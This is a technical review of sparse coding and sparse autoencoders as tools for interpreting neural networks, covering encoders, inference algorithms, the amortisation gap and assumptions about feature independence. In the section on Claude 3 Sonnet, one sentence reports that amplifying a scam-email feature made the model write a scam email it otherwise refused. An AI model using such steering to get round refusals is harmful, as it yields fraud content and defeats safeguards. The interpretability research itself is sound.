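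JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each atom, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. The sparsity penalty is λ times the number of active coefficients, so it penalizes strong and weak coefficients equally. Small changes to the weights usually don't change that number, so its gradient is usually zero and training uses an approximate gradient instead. Like Rehn and Sommer's model of V1, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders limit the number of active coefficients rather than their total size.

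### From word vectors to a commercial language model

Researchers were applying dictionary learning to the vectors inside language systems well before 2022. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several meanings, such as "tie" (a garment or a drawn match). Standard methods learn one vector for each word. Under a simplified model of how text is generated, they proved that this vector is approximately an average of the vectors the word's senses would have separately, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged 1,000 pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and compared the actual vectors with the predicted ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.91 for the GloVe method and 0.72 for another method.

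Any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore fitted one dictionary to the whole vocabulary, so that each atom has to be shared by many words. An atom for clothing, for example, can appear in "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) reports using 2,000 atoms, with five per word, and capturing English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker.

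A word vector of this kind is the same wherever the word occurs, but in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the activation for a word changes with its context. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to these activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and learned one dictionary for all the layers together. They reasoned that a feature from an early layer should persist because each layer adds its output to what came before. They kept the coefficients non-negative and found them by iterative optimisation, without an encoder.

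One atom in Yun and colleagues' dictionary responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer it was active for all senses of the word, but by layer 4 it was active mainly for the verb. A simple classifier that used only this atom's coefficient to identify the verb scored 96.5 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while a version of BERT trained for the task scored 96.3. Other atoms responded to strings of adjectives, or to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Yun and colleagues describe such dictionaries as typically overcomplete, though Templeton and colleagues call this one non-overcomplete.

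Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, brought the sparse autoencoder (SAE) into this work in a 2022 interim report. They generated artificial 256-dimensional activations from 512 known directions, with some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the directions when the penalty weight λ was within a fairly broad range and the dictionary had one to eight times as many atoms as there were true directions. Like the 1996 tests with known components, this showed that the method works when the data have the structure it assumes.

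Their results on a six-layer language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms, and the signs that had identified good settings on the artificial data were unclear. Sharkey later said that the autoencoders were probably undertrained. He also regretted giving a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, because many readers made too much of it.

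Two groups got clearer results from language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders on small models. According to Barez and colleagues, the atoms were more monosemantic than individual units, meaning each was more likely to respond to a single kind of thing.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a block of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096 atoms most closely. One of its atoms responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the cases in which the atom was active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

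To find out whether typical atoms were as clear, a co-author scored a sample of only 162 atoms and units without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for units, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Automated scoring by a language model, which covered many more, also favoured the atoms. As a control, the team trained an SAE on a copy of the network with its weights randomly shuffled. Many of that SAE's atoms responded to a single word or symbol, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the others. The interpretable atoms from the original network therefore reflect something that the network learned, beyond the statistics of its text.

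Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, training SAEs on activations from halfway through the network. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many atoms responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One atom responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to scam emails. When the researchers set the scam-email atom's coefficient to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

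About 65 per cent of the atoms in the largest dictionary were not active on any of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

### The two models side by side

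| Part | 1996 model of V1 | Sparse autoencoder on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Brightness of the 256 pixels in an image patch | Outputs of the units at one place in the network, for one token |
| Atom | An image pattern | A direction in the space of activations |
| Coefficient | Activity of one model neuron, positive or negative, found by repeated competition | Output of one hidden unit of the SAE, never negative, found in one pass |
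| Neuron | Carries a coefficient | Supplies one number of the data |
| Preprocessing | Whitening, and removal of the highest spatial frequencies | Scaling to a standard average size, and subtraction of a learned offset |
| Dictionary ratio | 192 atoms for 256 pixels, or roughly 1.6 per effective dimension | 1 to 256 atoms per unit in the one-layer transformer |
| Reconstruction error | 10% of the image variance | Up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet |
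| Purpose | To explain the receptive fields of simple cells | To describe what a trained network represents |

The ratio of dictionary size to input size means different things in the two cases. V1 has many more cells than incoming fibres, so the neurons in the 1996 model are the wider layer, and anatomy gives some idea of how much wider. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network's units are the narrower layer, and training has compressed a larger number of features into them. Nobody knows how many features there are, so researchers choose the number of atoms in an SAE largely according to their computing budget.

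Preprocessing also affects the SAE's result, though less visibly. Sparse coding's resemblance to V1 depended partly on whitening the photographs. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied every activation by the same number, which leaves the strong directions in the data strong. An SAE therefore still reduces its squared error mostly by reproducing those directions.

The 1996 model treats whatever the atoms miss as noise. In a network, the missing part may affect the output, and researchers can measure how much by running the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. When Bricken and colleagues did this with 4,096 atoms, the reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, measured against a network with the layer's activations set to zero. With 131,072 atoms, it preserved 94.5 per cent. They warned against reading such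 figures as the share of the layer they had explained, because a long tail of rare features may account for the rest.

For an SAE, the closest substitute for measured receptive fields is the effect of its atoms on the network's output, which SAE training does not use. Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script atom's contribution from the activations, and the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed an atom's coefficient at a high value, the generated text matched their interpretation of that atom. These interventions show that the network can use a direction in the expected way, but not that the direction belongs to a unique set from which the network builds its activations.

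### Practice in 2026

By November 2026 the L1 autoencoder served mainly as a baseline. Barez and colleagues report that TopK and JumpReLU are the most common versions for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and that public collections of trained dictionaries exist for open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Dictionaries for a model's middle layers usually have four to eight times as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. JumpReLU gives the most accurate reconstructions at a given level of sparsity, but more accurate reconstruction does not reliably make a dictionary more useful in later tasks.

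Researchers have also moved from describing activations to describing the computation between them. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input, so its atoms describe what the part does. Cross-layer transcoders let each atom contribute to the outputs of several later layers. They are not faithful enough to replace the original blocks. In an 18-layer model, this replacement left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the prompts.

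Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE atoms as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, partly because training from a different random start can give a substantially different dictionary. If researchers already know which concept they are looking for, it is often more direct to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect that concept in the activations.

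There is also reason to doubt the standard ways of judging a dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, such as tests of how well a verbal description predicts an atom's activity or how an edit along its direction changes the output. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

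## Inferring the code: repeated competition or one encoder pass

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every input, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) passes every input once through the same encoder. When the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the two codes are similar. In an overcomplete dictionary some atoms must overlap, and a single pass can then assign to one atom part of the input that another atom should represent.

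### A fresh optimisation for each input

For a fixed dictionary D, the code a of an input x minimises the sparse coding cost, here with λ times the sum of the coefficients' sizes as the penalty. No simple formula gives that code for dictionaries in general, so algorithms approach it in steps. A standard one is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, which repeats

a ← shrink(a + ηDᵀ(x − Da), ηλ)

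The residual x − Da is the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its inner product with each atom, and η scales the resulting change to the code. The function shrink(v, θ) moves each number in v towards zero by θ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is below θ.

The three atoms in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, illustrate the algorithm. Let the input be d2 and λ be 0.1. For this dictionary, a step size of 2/3 is small enough that no step raises the objective. Starting from zero, the code changes as follows.

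| After step | a1 | a2 | a3 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 × d2 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.87 × d2 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 × d2 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 × d2 |

The first step activates all three atoms, because d1 and d3 each overlap with the input by 0.5. Since d1 + d3 = d2, moving weight from d1 and d3 to d2 leaves the reconstruction unchanged from step 1 to step 13, and only the sparsity penalty drives the move. Each step shifts just 0.022, so this three-atom problem takes 13 steps to reach the right set. FISTA, a faster version, carries over some momentum from earlier steps.

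### Competition between units

The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen published in 2008, can minimise the same cost with units that resemble neurons. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a cell's voltage, and its coefficient is aᵢ = shrink(uᵢ, λ). The states follow

duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ, summing over all j other than i

As in the 1996 equation, bᵢ is the match between the input and atom i, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between atoms i and j. The match charges the unit, the term −uᵢ lets the charge leak away, and the sum is the inhibition from other units. A unit below the threshold has a coefficient of zero, so it inhibits nothing. An active unit inhibits another in proportion to its own coefficient and the overlap of their atoms, so it has no effect on a unit whose atom is perpendicular to its own. Units whose atoms have a negative overlap,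 such as d1 and d3, excite each other.

For the input d2, the states settle at (0.05, 1, 0.05). Only the second is above the threshold of 0.1, so the code is (0, 0.9, 0), the same as ISTA's. The threshold makes unneeded coefficients exactly zero, whereas the smooth penalty that Olshausen and Field used on photographs only made them small.

The inhibition produces explaining away, which is not specific to vision. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Olshausen co-authored, illustrates it with a wet lawn that either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof has no direct connection to the sprinkler. How much one piece of evidence counts therefore depends on the other evidence.

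### From many steps to one

Repeating such a calculation for billions of inputs is expensive. Amortised inference spends the effort once, in training, on a function that maps any input to an approximate code. The autoencoder of Ranzato and colleagues already worked this way in 2006. Gregor and LeCun, in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), derived such a function from ISTA itself. They noticed that one ISTA step has the form of a neural network layer:

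a ← shrink(Wx + Sa, θ)

In ISTA, W is ηDᵀ, S is the identity matrix minus ηDᵀD, and θ is ηλ. S produces the competition between atoms, since its entry for each pair of different atoms is −η times their overlap. Gregor and LeCun kept a small fixed number of steps and trained W, S and θ so that the output came close to the true sparse code. Their network is called LISTA, for learned ISTA.

If the iteration stops after the first step, only shrink(Wx, θ) remains, because the code starts at zero and so Sa is zero. If the coefficients cannot be negative, this is a ReLU with a bias of −θ, which is the encoder of an SAE. Chanin makes the same comparison in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* and adds that a single step should not, in theory, perform particularly well. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a paper from October 2026, formally defines an SAE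 as amortised sparse inference with a restricted encoder.

LISTA learns to imitate the codes for an existing dictionary, whereas an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together. An error in an SAE's encoder can therefore affect the dictionary as well as the code.

### What a threshold can repair

Suppose an SAE uses the three atoms as its encoder weights and gives each unit a bias of −0.1. The input d2 has matches of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with the atoms, so the code is (0.4, 0.9, 0.4). Because d1 + d3 = d2, this code reconstructs 1.3 times the input. The sparse coding objective is 0.215 for this code and 0.095 for the code that competition finds. The two 0.4s appear because the encoder computes each unit separately, so d1 and d3 are active for parts of the input that d2 already accounts for.

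Raising the threshold to 0.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0). Only the correct atom is now active, but at half strength. A JumpReLU encoder, which leaves values above its threshold unchanged, would return (0, 1, 0).

The higher threshold works only for inputs of about this strength. For 2 × d2, the matches are 1, 2 and 1, and the ReLU encoder with this threshold returns (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). This rebuilds the input exactly, so the squared error is zero even though two of the three active atoms are spurious. For 0.4 × d2, the encoder returns zeros. Competition with λ = 0.1 gives (0, 1.9, 0) for the strong input and (0, 0.3, 0) for the weak one. With the atoms as encoder weights, one threshold can separate the right atom from its neighbours only if the strongest input is less than twice as strong as the weakest.

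Changing the encoder weights does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a unit should respond to d2 but never to d1 alone or d3 alone, however strong they are. Its weight vector cannot have a positive match with d1 or d3, because a strong enough input would then exceed any threshold. The vector's match with d2 is the sum of its matches with d1 and d3, so it cannot be positive either, and the unit never responds to d2.

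A TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values, adds a crude form of competition. If the input is pure d2 at any strength, the encoder picks only d2 when k = 1, but must also activate another atom when k = 2. The values it keeps still include the overlaps between atoms, so for d1 + 0.3 × d2 it selects the right two atoms but assigns them 1.15 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.3.

### The amortisation gap

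The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code an encoder can produce and the best code that unrestricted inference would find. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE with a standard encoder must have one under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that inputs can have at least two active features, and that the dictionary keeps different sparse codes apart, so that a perfect algorithm could recover them. (The three atoms fail the last condition, since d2 and d1 + d3 are the same point.) The gap arises because the encoder first takes weighted sums of the M numbers in the activation, so its N values can vary in at most M independent ways. Applying a function to each value separately does not undo that compression.

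Vafaii and colleagues proved a related limit for individual units. They assume that features are on or off independently and that the activation contains normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, if an atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries can give the exact probability that the atom's feature is present. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where each unit's output depends on all the others.

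Neither proof says how large the gap is. O'Neill and Klindt measured it on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, in activations of eight dimensions. They compared four ways of finding the code:

- the standard SAE encoder
- an encoder with one or more additional hidden layers
- sparse coding, with optimisation for each input
- an SAE's dictionary with its encoder replaced by optimisation for each input

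To isolate inference, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* first gives the encoders the true codes as training targets. The encoder with additional layers consistently matched these codes better than the standard one, and wider layers helped further. On activations from GPT-2, a small language model, the earlier version of the paper reported that the more elaborate encoders gave similarly interpretable atoms. The 2025 version, with Alim Gumran as a third author, reports that they gave more interpretable ones.

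Inference is probably harder on the artificial data than in a language model. Two random directions in eight dimensions typically overlap by about 0.35, so three active features of unit strength produce interference of about 0.6 on an inactive one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2B, random directions overlap by about 0.02, and 100 active features would produce interference of about 0.2. This rough estimate assumes that feature directions are unrelated. Directions for similar things probably overlap more, and the gap between repeated competition and one encoder pass should be widest there.

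### Better inference on the same dictionary

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the encoder is the problem by replacing it with proper optimisation. It used artificial activations with between 50 and 10,000 features, and tested on combinations of features withheld from training. A classifier had to predict from the inferred code whether one particular feature exceeded 0.5.

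With the true dictionary, FISTA gave an accuracy of about 97 per cent on the new combinations at every size, so the problem is solvable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran FISTA with the dictionary of a trained SAE, once starting from zero and once from the encoder's output. Neither version recovered the true features meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, because the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which better inference cannot correct. They conclude that dictionary learning is the limiting factor.

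The encoder may still be at fault, because the SAE learned its dictionary through that encoder, and each training update to an atom depends on the inferred coefficients. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that inference in one pass favours dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, whatever the true directions are. Swapping the encoder after training leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it cannot correct this bias.

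Classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA throughout training, gives some support to this view at small scale. With 100 features, ten active at once and 47 dimensions, its recovery score (the average correlation between each true feature and its best-matching learned one) rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. But at 5,000 features, the classical method recovered the features about as poorly as the SAEs did, and its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

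In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) measured the gap on real language models with a similar swap, using orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the atom that best matches the residual, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats until it has k atoms. Given the input d2, it picks d2 first. The score was the share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserved.

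In layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the swap raised this score by 0.003 to 0.118. The largest gains came from an unusual kind of SAE that has 16,384 atoms, each with nonzero entries in only seven of the 2,048 dimensions, and must use the atoms themselves as encoder weights. Ordinary dictionaries of 240 and 816 atoms gained at most 0.007. They have fewer atoms than dimensions, so their atoms need not overlap much, and their encoder weights were free to differ from the atoms. The result is consistent with the gap growing with overlap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for a typical SAE, which has more atoms than dimensions and a free encoder.

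### Defects of SAEs and the shared encoder

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several known defects to amortised inference. Some atoms are never active, others are almost always active, and sometimes several atoms share one concept. In feature absorption, a general atom is inactive on certain inputs because a more specific atom has taken over its role there. Sun and colleagues found that raising sparsity usually worsened several of these defects together. Semi-amortised inference, which refines the encoder's output with a few ISTA steps for each input, reduced them significantly, as did inference without an encoder.

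A summary on the website Paper Notes lists some of the values. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, refinement lowered the share of dead atoms from 31 to 2 per cent and the normalised reconstruction error from 1.50 to 0.09. An error above 1 is worse than that of an all-zero reconstruction, so this SAE was poor before refinement. For a BatchTopK SAE, raising the number of steps from 5 to 50 cut the error from 0.48 to 0.05 but raised absorption slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12.

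Vafaii and colleagues point to less favourable results in the same experiments. Further refinement improved BatchTopK's reconstructions but hardly changed its scores when classifiers used its atoms to detect concepts. Inference without an encoder worsened concept splitting for a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased the number of dead atoms for a standard SAE on a Pythia model. Inferring each code separately therefore helps for some combinations of model and SAE, but not in general.

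Sun and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which groups of atoms have separate encoders and sparsity limits. It eliminated dead atoms on Gemma but scored below the standard SAE on the concept-detection tests.

### Iterative methods on language models

Other researchers have trained the dictionary with iterative inference from the start. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time based on what the earlier atoms have not explained. An atom for a specific detail then only has to account for what a more general atom left over. Vafaii and colleagues credit the method with capturing hierarchical features and add that users can change the sparsity level after training.

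In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 atoms and 300 million tokens. They reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse in sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from the coefficients of one or a few atoms. They also took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical work.

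LISTA has had a similar reception. Chanin had an AI agent try to improve SAEs on a synthetic benchmark with 16,000 known features, and the agent found Gregor and LeCun's paper and adapted the method. Together with several other changes, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.88 to 0.97. A single correction after the first pass worked best. With more than a few corrections, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. On language models, the setting that had worked best on the benchmark seemed to break the SAE, and weaker corrections had no effect that Chanin could distinguish from noise.

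Iterative inference can save training time if it removes the need to train an encoder. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary directly from a model's activations. They start with the most frequent activations and keep adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst from the dictionary so far. With a million tokens, ITDA performed about as well as SAEs trained on hundreds of millions and took about 1 per cent of the training time, so they could apply it to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

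The strongest result for iterative inference comes from Vafaii and colleagues. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It treats each atom as on or off and estimates the probability that it is on, updating the estimate ten times per input in the evaluation. An atom that is probably on lowers the probability of others that overlap with it positively. In ordinary training, an atom active for one input in 10,000 receives a ten-thousandth of the correction that a constantly active atom with the same error would receive. BeFOND's learning rule compensates for this, so rare atoms learn about as fast as common ones.

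They tested it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 atoms and compared it with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They used sparse probing with a single atom and a test called RAVEL, which measures whether editing the coefficients can change one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others.

| Method | Training tokens | Single-atom probing accuracy | RAVEL score |
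|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with conventional dictionary learning | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used to train Gemma Scope. Much of this reduction probably has causes other than explaining away. A one-pass SAE that Vafaii and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens also reached an accuracy of 0.774, so matching Gemma Scope does not require billions of tokens. They whitened the activations for their own models but kept Gemma Scope's original preprocessing. BeFOND also needs more computation per token, which they list as a limitation.

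The method in the last row of the table also optimised the code for each input, but it learned the dictionary with a standard optimiser and scored below the one-pass SAEs. On artificial data, however, removing the interactions between BeFOND's atoms reduced its recovery of the true directions, and the drop grew with overlap. Explaining away seems to help when the learning rule can make use of it, but the results on Gemma do not show how much explaining away and the learning rule each contribute to BeFOND's lead.

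### The case for the plain encoder

The clearest argument for one pass is speed. On a single graphics processor, Mendoza-Smith's encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens a second and the iterative algorithm about 13,000. At those rates, encoding 8 billion tokens would take a little over an hour with the encoder and about a week with the iterative algorithm. Combining the two approaches can recover some of the lost accuracy with moderate extra computation. In *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference*, Fujita (2026) found that a LISTA-style encoder followed by a few refinement steps did better on images than the encoder alone, and was still much faster than long optimisation.

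Another argument for using one encoder pass is that the units in a network's next layer compute weighted sums of the activation, much as an SAE's encoder does. If a feature can be recovered only by 50 rounds of competition, no single downstream unit can detect it, and the network may not be using it. On this view, a code that explains away every overlap might describe the activation accurately but be a worse guide to the network's behaviour. V1 is different because the competition there is part of the hypothesis about the neurons themselves.

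A weakness of the argument is that several successive layers of a network could carry out something like the steps of LISTA, each correcting the previous layer's estimates. A unit may also need only a rough estimate, good enough for the usual inputs, which is what a trained encoder provides.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example in which the number of dimensions needed to recover features depends heavily on the method. Suppose a network has a million possible features, with 100 active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, an iterative method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096, which is enough only for the iterative method. An SAE's encoder adds a threshold to the linear readout, so it falls somewhere in between. If networks of this size read their features with single weighted sums, they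 must hold fewer than a million features, use fewer than 100 at once, or tolerate a good deal of interference.

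## The assumed causes: separate, independent and rare

Even perfect inference only finds the code that best fits the model's assumptions about what produced the data. The sparse coding cost assumes that the causes of an input add up, each in some amount, that they occur independently, that only a few are present at a time, and that each is a separate item that can have its own atom. The independence assumption comes from the penalty, which is a sum over coefficients and so corresponds to a prior with a separate factor for each one. Olshausen and Field judged their dictionary by its resemblance to simple cells, and a model can pass that test even if some of its assumptions are false. But reading an SAE's atoms as a list of what a network represents depends on the assumptions being true.

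### Sums and signs

Photographs break the first assumption because objects hide whatever is behind them. Where a branch crosses the sky, the pixels show only the branch. A sum of atoms can still approximate such a patch by representing the branch's outline as an edge, but the atoms then describe the pattern of light, not the objects that caused it.

Activations look more promising, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced. But the direction a feature contributes could still depend on which other features are present. Shi and colleagues start their theory by assuming that features add together in fixed directions. Trained networks may depart from this assumption, because *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that some of the error SAEs leave is non-linear.

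The coefficients in the sum can be negative in the 1996 model but not in an SAE. A negative coefficient on an image atom reverses its contrast, turning an edge that is bright on the left into one that is bright on the right. Photographs contain both kinds of edge, and one atom can represent both. A cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so V1 would need two cells for such an atom. Hoyer restricted sparse coding to non-negative coefficients in 2002. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) shows that when the atoms are perpendicular, the best code under this restriction is the output of a ReLU layer.

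Restricting coefficients to non-negative values seems right for features of text. Mentioning a date has no opposite, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the reverse of a feature's direction need not correspond to any valid concept. A network may also use the reverse direction for an unrelated feature. When two rare features share one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂, a signed dictionary can represent both with one atom, which merges them into a single feature with a positive and a negative end. A non-negative dictionary needs two atoms, one for each feature.

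The restriction also removes some ambiguity. The three atoms in the plane satisfy d1 = d2 − d3, so a signed code can rebuild the input d1 as (0, 1, −1), while the only exact non-negative code is (1, 0, 0). But when a property has two opposite ends, such as the contrast of an edge in a vision model, the SAE needs an atom for each end, and the code does not show that the two belong together.

### Filters that respond together

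By about 2000, vision researchers knew that the coefficients of natural images are not independent, even when computed with a method meant to make them independent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) wrote in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* that the estimated components "are often not at all independent".

For example, two filters can have the same position, slant and stripe width, but with the stripes of one at phase 0 and those of the other at 90 degrees. If a patch contains matching stripes of strength s at phase ψ, the filters' outputs are about s·cos ψ and s·sin ψ. Over many patches with random phases, the two outputs are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because both are zero whenever the patch has no such stripes. Their combined strength, the square root of the sum of their squares, equals s at every phase. With s = 1, the outputs are 0.87 and 0.5 at a phase of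 30 degrees, and 0.26 and 0.97 at 75 degrees, and the combined strength is 1 in both cases.

*Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) groups the model's components and maximises the independence of the groups' combined strengths instead of the independence of single outputs. The combined strengths became insensitive to phase and to small shifts, much like the responses of complex cells. The topographic model of 2001 replaces fixed groups with an ordering that puts strongly dependent components close together, as cells with similar preferences lie close together in V1. According to Aalto University's *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, every neighbourhood in this ordering corresponds to one complex cell.

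Sparse coding and ICA had found edge filters despite the false assumption. But the assumption had hidden the relations between the filters, which turned out to account for a second type of cell.

### Dependence between tokens and between patches

An SAE's prior also treats the code for each token as independent of the codes for other tokens, because its objective adds up the penalty token by token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Priors in Time* and measure how far language model activations depart from it. They tried to rebuild each token's activation in two pretrained models as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. Some of this is automatic, since 500 unrelated vectors would account for about a quarter of the variance in a space of 2,000 dimensions, but most of it is not.

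Lubana and colleagues also found that the activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on. If later tokens carry more features than earlier ones, a fixed number of active atoms cannot suit both.

Codes can still reflect a relation that the prior ignores. For example, neighbouring tokens with similar activations will often get similar codes because the encoder treats similar inputs similarly. The prior matters most when the sparsity limit is too low for the code to include every feature present, because the objective then does not reward keeping the same features from one token to the next.

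Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, in which an attention layer predicts part of each activation from the preceding tokens and the sparsity penalty applies only to the remainder. They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, and it explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs, for example 73 per cent on simple stories against 72 for a BatchTopK SAE. Within a story, the predicted part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events, whereas SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predicted part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes linked them according to the misleading one.

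The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its predicted part uses earlier tokens while an ordinary SAE uses only one activation. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may not be independent over time either.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* makes the same argument for vision models, where each activation belongs to one patch of an image. Shuffling the patches leaves an SAE's objective unchanged. Yet in the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours account for more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. The paper proposes Spatial-SAE, which gives each patch two codes. An attention layer estimates a smooth code from the neighbouring patches alone, and a second encoder produces a code for whatever the smooth code leaves out. The objective penalises differences between neighbours' smooth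 codes.

The paper compared Spatial-SAE with standard SAEs on synthetic data with known features, in 300 matched runs for each of four SAE types. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Spatial-SAE won.

| Measure | TopK and BatchTopK (each) | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the true features | 100 | 85.7 | 98.7 |
| Less mixing of features | 100 | 87.7 | 96.0 |
| Detection of active features | 100 | 85.0 | 100 |
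| Reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The average win rate over the three measures of feature quality is 96 per cent. The test suited Spatial-SAE because the synthetic data combined smooth regions with small local details, although they did not come from exactly the prior that the method assumes. A win rate also does not measure the size of the gain. The spatial penalty improved the detection score by at most 6.9 percentage points over the same two-code network without the penalty.

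On real DINOv2 activations, the best atom for each kind of object or surface reached 65.4 per cent of a supervised probe's detection score, compared with 57.5 per cent for a standard TopK SAE. Reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine spatial detail. The standard SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for coarse patterns and by 0.37 for fine ones. The paper argues that the fine detail does not encode concepts. That is plausible for grass and ceilings, but the network may still use the detail for boundaries and small objects.

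### When one feature implies another

Features are furthest from independent when one never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" by perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1. The first feature is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the second in 5 per cent. The activation for "short" is s + w, because both features are present.

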